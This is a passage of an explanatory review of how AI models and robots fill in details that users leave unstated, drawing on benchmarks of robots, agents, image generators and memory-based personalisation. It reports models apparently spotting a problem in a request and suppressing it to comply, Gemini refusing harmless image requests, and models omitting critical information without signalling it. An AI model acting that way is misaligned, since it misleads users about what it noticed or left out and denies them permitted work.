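| 3 | 36.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 51.0 | 30 |

Inferring the task first helped at every level. Inferring the person's wider plan as well helped only at level 4, and it made the unambiguous requests harder. Part of the improvement may come from extra training information, since the models with an intention step learned from the correct intentions and the plain model did not. But OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo also improved, without any further training, when the researchers prompted it to work out the task before acting. Its score at level 2 rose from 25% to 36%.

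The small models did better than people at levels 3 and 4, more because they had learned which goals tend to occur in HandMeThat than because they understood people. A robot in a real home has no such list of goals to learn from. GPT-4 Turbo relied on general knowledge, and in one case it fetched a radish for someone who was making soup. That was a reasonable guess, but it counted as a mistake because soup with radish was not among the benchmark's goals.

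### Robots in 2025 and 2026

SayCan chose from a fixed list of skills in a kitchen with known contents. Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The main difficulty is coping with unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) points out that every home has different objects in different places, so a robot has to work out even a simple task anew.

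*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same company's model from April 2026, which fills in details at several levels. If someone asks it to "clean the kitchen", one part of the system turns the request into a next step, such as "open the fridge door". Those words still leave out how to grasp the handle, so an image generator produces pictures of what the robot's cameras should see shortly afterwards, including the position of the gripper. The main model then moves the arm to match them. Some details are easier to show than to describe, and the paper gives the example of what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like.

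The system also supplies standards that people rarely mention, such as folding a shirt well. Its training data included clumsy and failed attempts, and the researchers labelled these with the speed of each attempt, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When someone gives the robot an instruction, the software can add a request for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. A person can also coach it aloud through a new task, one step at a time, which is how the robot got a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers can then use the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps. After that, the robot can do the task from a short request, without more coaching.

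Google DeepMind has also moved quickly. In July 2026 it announced a model that controls a robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as a way to complete a broad range of complex tasks. Its successor followed in November, with better dexterity, reliability and safety, according to *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). In the summer, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described robots across the field as still far from ready for the home.

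These models can turn a short request into a long series of sensible movements, but the result may still not be what the person wanted. For example, a robot can clean a kitchen thoroughly but throw out leftovers that its owner was saving for lunch.

### "The heated one"

People also refer to objects indirectly, with words such as "it" or "this heavy thing". In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) tested how well robot planners handle such expressions. They note that these expressions are especially common among children and older people, who would also be among those relying most on a household robot.

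The researchers started with simple household tasks in a simulator, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. They chose tasks that a version of the SayCan planner, running on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, had completed when the instructions were clear. They added a conversation before each instruction and replaced object names with vaguer expressions. In one case "the potato" became "the heated one", and the planner chose a plate instead.

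This version of SayCan completed 46.9% of the tasks when the conversation used clear names throughout. Its success rate fell to 30.1% when the final instruction used vague expressions, and to 22.1% when most of the earlier conversation used them too. Across the planners that Jiang and colleagues tested, vague expressions reduced success rates by between 7.4 and 36.9 percentage points.

Most of the additional failures occurred because the SayCan planner didn't identify the right object. This happened in 22.6% of tasks with clear names and 53.9% with the vaguest wording. Failures in which it identified the object but got the steps wrong became slightly less common, presumably because it reached that stage less often.

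When the researchers explicitly prompted the language model to work out what "the heated one" meant, it correctly identified the potato. So they added a step that rewrites the instruction in clear terms before planning begins, much as FISER infers the task before choosing actions. This raised the planner's average success rate by 6.5 points. With the full conversation available, however, the gain was 12.1 points when the names were already clear and only 7.2 when they were vaguest. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from condensing a long conversation into a short instruction, and the vague words remain hard to resolve.

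Current models would probably do better. Jiang and colleagues concentrated on small language models from 2024 because many robots have limited onboard computing power. Their planners also worked from text alone, whereas a robot with a camera might notice which object was steaming.

### When the scene does not fit the request

A camera can supply a missing detail, but it can also show that the request does not fit the scene. The frying pan that someone wants washed may not be on the stove, or there may be two laptops when the instruction mentions "the computer". *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice such problems, using 654 images paired with requests that sound reasonable but do not fit what the image shows. Besides missing objects and multiple matches, the test includes tasks that are impossible or unsafe with what is available. One request is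 to clean a marble statue safely, but the tools in the picture are vinegar and steel wool, which would damage it. The largest group, product pages that contradict themselves, is less relevant to robots.

The nine models tested usually went along with the request. A model asked to wash the missing frying pan might give steps for checking that the stove is off and then grasping the pan. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had the best overall result, pointing out the problem in 40.36% of cases. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did so in 31.49%.

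The models did much better when the researchers asked about the problem directly, for example whether the object was in the scene. The table shows the results for o3.

| Problem | Noticed while answering the request | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Object missing | 28.16% | 96.47% |
| Several objects match | 37.80% | 97.56% |
| Task impossible or unsafe | 41.77% | 78.48% |
| Contradictory product page | 25.36% | 75.36% |

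So o3 could usually see that the pan was missing, but it rarely checked. When Yan and colleagues required it to ask a clarifying question before answering, its score rose above 94%. But every item in the test had something wrong with it, so a model that questioned every request would have done very well. The results do not show how often o3 would ask about a pan that was on the stove.

The researchers suspect that models often recognise a problem and then suppress it in order to comply. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning before answering, o3 identified the problem 14.53 percentage points more often in its reasoning than in its final answer overall. Almost all of that gap came from the product pages. The two scores were nearly the same for missing objects, multiple matches and impossible tasks, the scenes that matter most for robots, so o3 seems mainly to have overlooked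 the problem there. The older GPT-4o showed a larger gap in those scenes, especially for impossible tasks.

No robot moved in this test, and all nine models are now old. Developers have since started to test for the same weakness in robots. According to The Next Web, Google DeepMind released a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 that checks whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and reports when a task is impossible. Some planners can ask a person for help when several actions look plausible.

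### Why a wrong guess costs more in a room

If a chatbot misunderstands a question, the person can usually ignore the answer and ask again, but a robot's mistake has physical effects. If the robot from 2019 pours water over the bell peppers, someone has to dry them, and asking again won't undo the spill. Even a harmless mistake takes time. TidyBot needed 15 to 20 seconds to put away each object, and its owner may need longer than that to find a sock in the wrong drawer.

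Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If a robot picks up the wrong can, it may perform every later step perfectly and still deliver the wrong item. SayCan had little chance of catching such an error, because its only feedback was the estimate of which skills would succeed next. Longer tasks also have more steps that can go wrong. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. In the practice kitchen, SayCan completed all 15 single-action requests but only 47% of the longest ones.

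The damage from a wrong guess also depends on which detail the robot is guessing. TidyBot used the same summarising method to decide whether to place an object gently or toss it into a box. From four examples, it could conclude that shirts should be placed and socks tossed. Mishandling a T-shirt does little harm, but tossing glasses by mistake would break them. An accuracy of 91.2% could be acceptable for choosing a drawer but far too low for choosing what to toss.

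The worst mistakes can injure people. In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model it released in July, Google DeepMind (2026) names healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The company says the model notices nearby people better than earlier models did, and stops the robot until the area is clear. This protects people near the robot whatever its task, but it doesn't help someone whose robot has misunderstood which bottle they wanted from the medicine cabinet.

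## How often is the guess what the user wanted?

How often the guess is right depends mostly on which detail is missing. Models do best with details that nearly everyone agrees on, and they can find some others in a photo, a file or a phone's settings. When people's preferences differ and nothing available to the model shows what this user wants, even a very capable model will often guess wrong.

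### Details most people agree on

Companies that build products on language models write a standing prompt, which the model receives along with each customer's question. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to requirements that these prompts leave out. In one example, a developer tells an AI travel adviser to be friendly and not to make bookings. The prompt doesn't mention visas, so a customer who wants a week in China may or may not hear about the entry rules.

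The researchers drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some requirements came from prompts that developers already used, some from a language model told to imagine what could go wrong, and some from mistakes that smaller models had made. Each test prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of its task's prompts, then compared how often models met a requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted. A script or another language model checked the outputs. A human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of 1,095 judgments by the language model.

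On average, models met a requirement about 23 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, a model still met the unstated requirement on at least 98 of 100 test inputs. The three models, all now old, were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The best was o3-mini, a reasoning model, at 44.7%. The version of the paper that Yang and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same main figures.

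| Type of requirement | Share that models met almost always without being told |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only to some requests | 22.9% |
| Came from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Came from imagining what could go wrong | 40.0% |
| Came from mistakes in earlier outputs | 21.5% |

Models often began with a short summary or avoided special characters without being told to. Yang and colleagues suggest that such preferences are nearly universal, so developers have built them into models during training. A weather warning, by contrast, matters only for certain trips at certain times of year. The 70.7% figure is rough because only five of the 60 requirements concerned format. The gap between general and conditional requirements is better supported, since it compares 36 general requirements with 24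 conditional ones.

The figure for conditional requirements is also inflated, because the checker counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. If a weather warning is relevant to 20 of the 100 travel questions, a model that never gives one still scores 80%, and a model that gives it in 18 of those 20 cases scores 98%. If the warning were relevant to only two questions, a model that never gave it would also score 98% and count as having guessed the requirement.

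The overall 41.1% depends heavily on how the researchers put together their list of requirements. It is the weighted average of the last three rows in the table, and about 35% of the requirements came from existing prompts and 42% from observed mistakes. A list taken only from existing prompts would have given 65%, and one taken only from mistakes about 22%. When the researchers repeated the procedure for health advice and lesson planning, the share fell to 25.1%.

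The 65.2% figure also means that much of what developers ask for in their prompts is what the model would do anyway. Only about one in seven of the requirements in their prompts was conditional, although models miss conditional requirements most often.

### When an update changes the guess

If a prompt leaves out a requirement, the result depends on the model's default, which can change whenever its developer releases a new version. To see how much this matters, Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and, separately, three versions of Llama 3 70B.

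Most model updates changed little or improved the outputs. But compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to write product descriptions that a reader could skim. In the two additional tasks, the rates of decline were 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

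A developer can also cause such a change by editing another part of the prompt. Across prompts that all omitted a given requirement, the success rate had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for prompts that stated it. Conflicting requirements could cause some of that variation, so the researchers removed them and recalculated. The difference grew, with a standard deviation of more than 7 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones.

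Listing every requirement in the prompt causes problems of its own. The models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated just one. When it stated 19, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements also interfere with each other. For example, asking for a code explanation that a beginner can follow made the models less likely to describe how the code handles errors.

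Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for the best subset of requirements to state. It tended to drop the ones the model already met by default. With Llama 3.3, this improved the average result by 3.8% and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. Model updates can change the defaults, so a developer who leaves out a requirement on purpose still has to test for it after every update.

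### How many outputs a developer has to read

Developers often discover a missing requirement by reading outputs until something looks wrong, then adding an instruction. Yang and colleagues calculated how much reading this takes. An output reveals the gap only if the requirement is relevant to that input, the output violates it and the developer notices. If these have probabilities p_r, p_v and p_n, the chance that one output reveals the gap is their product, and the chance that N outputs all fail to reveal it is (1 − p_r p_v p_n)ᴺ. To find the gap with probability p_s, the developer has to read this many outputs:

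N = log(1 − p_s) / log(1 − p_r p_v p_n)

Suppose visa rules are relevant to 20% of travel questions, the model omits them from half of those answers, and the developer notices every omission. Each output then has a 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 chance of revealing the problem. For a 95% chance of finding it, the developer has to read 29 outputs, since log(0.05) / log(0.9) is about 28.4. A developer who reads only ten has about a 35% chance of missing it.

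The other rows below apply the same formula to different values.

| Relevant to | Violated when relevant | Noticed when violated | Outputs to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | 50% | 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 29 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 59 |
| 5% | 20% | 100% | 299 |

Even these numbers may be optimistic. The formula assumes that each output is an independent draw from what customers ask, but a developer who tests the adviser on 29 domestic trips will learn nothing about how it handles visas. Someone who has never thought about entry rules may also see nothing wrong with an itinerary that ignores them, in which case p_n is close to zero and reading more outputs will hardly help.

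### Details the surroundings reveal

An agent can't know from general knowledge which of someone's files have a backup, but it can check. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a paper from the data company Labelbox, tests whether agents make such checks, using 205 scenarios based on actions that an iPhone can perform. In each, the agent gets a short request and a list of apps and settings it can use. It does not see their current state, so it has to look up what it needs to know. It can take up to 50 steps but cannot ask the user a question. One language model simulates the phone, and another judges the result.

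In one example, the user says "Delete old documents to free up space". The user presumably wants to keep documents that belong to active projects and any file that has no other copy, but an agent could simply delete the largest old files. The simulated phone deletes a file in the same way whether or not a backup exists, so the agent gets no warning. To pass, the agent has to think of checking the backups before it deletes anything. An agent that skips the check fails even if every file it deletes happens to have a backup.

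An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement on the list. The researchers tested 16 models, and the table shows results for six. The last column covers the 56 scenarios about actions with severe and irreversible consequences, such as losing files.

| Model | All scenarios passed | Scenarios about irreversible actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
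| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Agents that failed had often done most of the job. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the requirements in an average scenario. Extra reasoning time added only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the other models.

These pass rates are much lower than they would be for a random sample of everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected scenarios that leading models found difficult. One language model drafted each scenario, and a leading model tried it. If the leading model passed, the drafting model was instructed to make a small change that would cause it to fail. This repeated until the leading model failed or the process reached a limit. Human reviewers then revised the drafts and kept a scenario only if at least one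 leading model scored 70% or less and at least one other scored 100%. The second condition ensured that every scenario was solvable. But the selection removed every request that all the leading models handled well, and there may be many of those in ordinary use.

Agents often acted without first checking for relevant information. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture. The user's iPhone was playing through an Apple TV in the classroom, which had its own caption settings, but most agents turned on captions in the iPhone's settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the sound was going and turned on the right captions. Agents skipped this check in 73% of scenarios of this type. When asked to archive old documents, 68% of agents did not look at the file details, which would have shown that some documents were awaiting legal review.

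Agents also left tasks half finished. In one task, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent has to switch on mono audio, so that both earbuds play the full sound, and centre the phone's balance setting, which favours one side. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that 89% of agents switched on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance.

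Some of the hidden requirements are more debatable. In one scenario, a user asks for fewer distractions while reading, and the phone is playing ocean sounds. An agent that turns the sounds off is supposed to turn them on again afterwards. Some people would want that, but others would prefer silence. Two experts checked that each scenario relied on widely shared expectations, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that people of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds may expect something different. Some failures may therefore be reasonable choices that the researchers would not have made.

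### Details in a picture

People who attach a photo to a question often rely on it to explain what they mean. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) collected 653 of these questions from Korean online communities. GPT-5.1 wrote a more explicit version of each question, and three people checked and corrected the new versions. In one original question, someone has taken down a hook and asks how to remove the part that remains. The explicit version asks about the metal fitting left on the ceiling after removing a white hanger.

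The researchers scored each answer against a short checklist. They tested 45 models and compared six of them on both versions of the question. All six scored higher when the question was explicit. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7%. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, rose from 21.2% to 43.0%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the difficulty comes from what users leave out, but explicit wording recovered less than a fifth of the marks GPT-5 had lost. Besides clarifying what people wanted, the rewrites described the photo, and one named the video game and quest that a screenshot came from. A model might correctly interpret a question about whether there are more baby dragons to find, but fail to answer it because it does not recognise the game. The improvement therefore comes from both clarifying the user's intention and helping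 the model identify what is in the picture.

The scores are low partly because the researchers removed questions that three older models answered well. This matters less for the comparison, since both versions cover the same questions.

Web search partly made up for unclear wording, raising GPT-5's score on the original questions to 55.6%, slightly below the 57.6% it scored on the explicit ones without search. A question such as "How do I do this?" gives the model nothing useful to search for until it works out what "this" is.

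In a smaller test with 100 English questions, explicit wording helped by only 3.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 7.8 to 21.7 in Korean. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge that Korean users take for granted but that is rare in training data dominated by English. A detail that people widely agree on is easy to guess only if the model has learned enough from those people. For example, models identified orange bags beside a rural road as safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers know that they are sandbags for winter snow.

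### Details only the user knows

A parent who tells a shopping assistant "I need something to keep him busy" may have a particular toy in mind, but the assistant can't identify it from general knowledge. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well models find the intended task by talking to the user. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of decision-making when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's true task and how much of it they currently have in mind. The assistant sees only the conversation, and after each message from the user it must either keep talking or start work.

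Another language model plays the user. It knows the true task, in this case buying a toy excavator truck, and reveals more about it as the assistant responds. The conversation can last up to 15 turns. After each turn, the researchers separately ask the assistant to rank 15 possible tasks, including the true one. The assistant succeeds if it ranks the true task first when it decides to start work. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

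The 14 models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. When the user started with a very vague request, the models identified the right task on average 22.0% of the time for shopping, 27.6% for professional work and 32.2% for command-line work. Individual models varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on command-line tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 12.9% on shopping, where it usually started work after one or two turns. All 14 scored between 81% and 88% on shopping tasks that left nothing out. These models are the newest in any of the four studies, but all date from before July 2026, and later ones may do better.

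Dai and colleagues also report that people succeeded 48.0% of the time. That is not directly comparable with the averages above, because the human test used only five products and its simulated user started with a more detailed request. On the same five products, the typical model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. Only 50 people took part, with one conversation each. People's lead over the typical model is fairly clear, but their 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. Success also varied widely by product. Most models identified the dog treats more than 80% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Almost no model ever identified the travel mug, which people identified 18% of the time.

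The researchers then gave the models the conversations the human assistants had held. The median success rate rose to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models did better than those assistants. The models could therefore work out the task about as well as people once someone had drawn the necessary information out of the user.

The test is stricter than most users would be. For shopping, the 14 wrong answers were products from the same Amazon search, so an assistant could correctly conclude that the parent wanted a toy digger and still fail by choosing a different digger. Many parents would be happy with either. The assistant also could not see the 15 products during the conversation, so it was hard to ask about the features that distinguished them. A real shopping assistant could look at the listings first. The low scores therefore measure how hard it is to identify one exact choice, and people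 would probably be unhappy with the result less often than the scores suggest.

Training improved the guesses somewhat. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its success rate on shopping rose from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong changed much more, falling from 53.0% to 18.8%. In most of the conversations where the trained model still chose the wrong product, it spread its confidence over several candidates, which would give it a reason to check with the user before buying.

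## Whose idea of normal fills the gap?

A model's default reflects what was typical in its training data, which may be wrong for the person asking. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, describes an Asian student at MIT who asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her headshot look more professional. The tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Her request left open what should change, but most people would expect something like better lighting or a plainer background.

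### What a picture has to show

A story about a boss addressing the workers can leave out the boss's age, sex and skin colour, but a picture of the scene has to show them unless the boss faces away. A description of any reasonable length omits most of what a picture contains, so an image model has to choose the rest. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) argues that the model will probably rely on correlations in its training data, which include social stereotypes. The risk that the picture repeats a stereotype is greater when the prompt specifies less.

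Some omitted details have no neutral value. The example "a man counting money in a car" leaves out the design of the banknotes and which side the steering wheel is on, which both depend on the country. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" leaves out the food and the kind of animal, which depend on local customs.

Hutchinson and colleagues propose two ways to handle this. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the system keeps the picture as vague as the words, for example by using stick figures or blurring the background. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", it produces several pictures that together cover the possible readings. They expect the second to be more practical, since many ambiguities in language have no visual equivalent. They leave open how to measure diversity and which possibilities the set should include.

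### How strong the defaults are

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) measured such defaults with 1,831 scenes based on recorded stereotypes. Each scene has a neutral prompt, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", one that adds a detail fitting the stereotype ("Black"), and one that adds a detail contradicting it ("White"). Given the neutral prompts, Qwen-Image, an open image model, drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. The researchers kept only scenes where the model already leaned towards the stereotype, so these are not rates for everyday prompts. The figures also depend on which model judged the pictures, and a second judge put them at 37% and 3.5%.

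A user who notices a default and asks for something else may still get the default. In scenes where all three pictures from neutral prompts showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of the requests that agreed with the stereotype but only 54% of those that contradicted it. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every picture sampled.

The older model Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern. OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2 scored slightly higher than Qwen-Image for stereotyped defaults on the neutral prompts. It also matched those prompts much more reliably, so it may be better at following requests that go against its defaults.

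### The prompt that the user does not see

In many commercial image generators, a language model fills in some of the details before the image model starts. The software sends the language model the user's few words along with standing instructions. A research prompt in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) shows what these instructions can look like. It asks for a description of 100 to 180 words that keeps every detail the user stated and fills in "the most likely choice" for anything visually important that is missing. The image model then draws from the longer description, which doesn't indicate which words came from the user.

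*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines prompt rewriting in two systems from OpenAI and one from Google. Developers can retrieve the rewritten prompts through the programming interface, but people using the websites don't see them and usually can't turn the rewriting off.

| User's prompt, in English | System | Some of the details added |
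|---|---|---|
| "a couple" | Imagen 4 | A man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset |
| "a family" | DALL-E 3 | A picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children |
| "a lawyer in Finland" | GPT-Image-1.5 | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| "an opposition politician in Australia" | DALL-E 3 | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |

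The first two rows show opposite ways of filling a gap. Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a conventional man and woman, while DALL-E 3 gave each member of the family a different ethnicity. DALL-E 3's output looks like an attempt to counter a narrow default, but neither user chose the people in the picture.

To find out whose idea of normal the systems use, the researchers took 280 everyday scenes and submitted each one in English without naming a place. They then submitted the same scenes for 31 combinations of language and place. A separate model converted each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The researchers compared the embeddings using this score:

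markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

Here e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt with no place, e₁ is the embedding for the same scene in a named place, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. A score of zero means naming the place made no difference to the measured meaning.

When a user names no country, the rewritten prompt most resembles the one for the United States, which had the lowest average score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Language may account for part of the difference, since the American prompts were in English, like the prompts that named no country.

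A high score is not a fault in itself, because a street in Finland should look different from one in Texas. A high score is more of a problem when the same few details appear whatever the subject. For the Swiss and Nordic prompts, 77% to 96% of scenes contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, such as "snow" or "chalet", even though the subjects included politics, advertising and family life.

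Urman and colleagues then tested whether the rewriting itself caused the stereotypes. They gave original and rewritten prompts to two image models that do no rewriting of their own. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos distinctive of the Australian pictures and pubs distinctive of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the image models added details such as bindis even when given the original prompts. This experiment covered four English-speaking countries and used rewrites from one small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. A larger model might rely less on clichés.

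Developers' standing instructions can also affect the result when a language model interprets the prompt without rewriting it. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared eight image models and found more demographic skew in those that used a language model. Removing the standing instructions weakened the association between neutral job titles and gender before the model had drawn anything. The skew score measures distance from an even split between groups, which few real professions have, so it does not show how far the pictures depart from reality.

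Park and colleagues also built a correction called FairPro, which writes new instructions for each prompt and varies only what the user left open. Given the prompt "A female data engineer", it keeps the engineer female but can vary her age and ethnicity. FairPro reduced the skew with almost no loss of accuracy, but it depends on correctly recognising which details are open, and the prompt's wording alone may not show that.

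### Google's correction in 2024

Google had tried to correct the defaults in its Gemini chatbot, which began creating pictures of people in February 2024. According to Gizmodo (2024), the pictures included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and users complained that Gemini refused to draw white people. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after launching it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the offence and bias were "completely unacceptable".

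Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning rewrote prompts or changed the image model.

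A request for a picture of a Viking does not mention ethnicity, but history largely settles it. Gemini treated ethnicity as unspecified anyway. Minsky expected better evidence to replace a default easily, but Gemini's correction overrode the historical evidence.

With the correction turned off, the model would have gone back to its uncorrected defaults, so the choice still would not have been left to the user. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of how image models depict different cultures, mostly objected to Western defaults. Some accepted that a vague prompt needs some default, as long as it is not always Western. They suggested showing pictures from a range of cultural settings, much as Hutchinson and colleagues had proposed.

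A set of pictures lets the user see that there was a choice. If a system drew only one picture for each request for "a mover", a man half the time and a woman the other half, its output would be balanced overall, but each user would still see only one person.

### Using a person's own history

Another remedy is to replace the general default with a personal one, as TidyBot did when it learned one household's habits. Image systems can do something similar. *Premier* (2026) describes an earlier system, Tailored Visions, in which a language model infers a user's tastes from past prompts and rewrites new prompts to suit them. There is some evidence that using a person's history helps. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) cites studies in which past posts and reviews made generated text substantially more relevant.

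The results are less encouraging for everyday questions to a chatbot. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used memories from their chats and recent lives, and the other did not.

| Model and instruction | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
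|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, same instruction | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2, same instruction | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same instruction | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| All three models, use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The benefit seems to depend on the model, and pushing for more personal detail made the answers less popular. Small differences mean little, because people who repeated their judgments three days later made the same choice only 68% of the time. The researchers selected the questions where memory changed the answer most, so memory would probably make less difference in ordinary use, for better or worse. People judged whole answers, so the results do not show how often a memory filled a particular gap correctly.

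### When an old preference does not apply

A personal history can be accurate and still mislead. *EvoMemState* (2026) gives the example of someone who used to enjoy hiking, later came to prefer beaches, and now has a knee injury. A system that retrieves only the first fact may suggest a hiking holiday.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, describe a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that applies the saved preference will recommend the wrong music. The researchers suggest weighing the preference against the wording of the request:

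P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is what the person wants, m is the stored memory and q is the request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person wants fast music 90% of the time and calm music 10% of the time. They ask for help sleeping 1% of the times they want fast music and 40% of the times they want calm music. Multiplying each pair gives 0.009 for fast music and 0.04 for calm music. When they ask for help sleeping, the probability that they want calm music is therefore 0.04 / (0.009 + 0.04), or about 82%, despite their usual taste.

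Models often fail to make this adjustment. When the right decision was to ignore a preference, people recognised this 86% of the time, while the four models tested did so 6% to 38% of the time. GPT-5 did so 12% of the time, though it was right 82% of the time when the preference should have determined the answer.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, found the same problem in formal messages written on a user's behalf. One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" because the user liked a humorous tone. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48% of the preferences it should have left out, and GPT-5.2 applied 40.95%. An instruction to use only suitable preferences reduced Gemini's use of unsuitable ones to 12.80% and lowered its use of suitable ones by less than four percentage points. Feng and colleagues had also told their models to judge whether a memory applied, but got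 much worse results. The cases in *BenchPreS* may be easier, since each preference clearly did or did not suit the recipient.

Users can see a misplaced joke, but they often can't tell when an answer leaves something out. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how a saved preference for "short, simple answers" affects advice on 100 everyday decisions. The share of answers that left out critical information rose in all five models, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers could still include critical information. When asked where to put a generator, Gemini gave a 23-word answer that kept the warning about distance from the house.

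The same saved preference for brevity also affected choices that depend on a person's values. When asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini chose the train without setting out the trade-off, although the user had not said what mattered to them. Gemini made this kind of choice for the user in 38% of such cases, whereas the five models almost never did so without the saved preference.

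Models can also create such preferences themselves. When a user mentioned in a chat that they were anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms, the models usually saved this as a general trait. Later answers on other subjects then left out critical information slightly more often. But some of that increase also appeared after the same chat without the remark, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear effect from the remark itself. In four of the five models, Cahyono restored more of the missing information by having the model list the essential points before it looked at the user's profile than by telling it not to leave out anything important.

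## Why do models rarely say that they have guessed?

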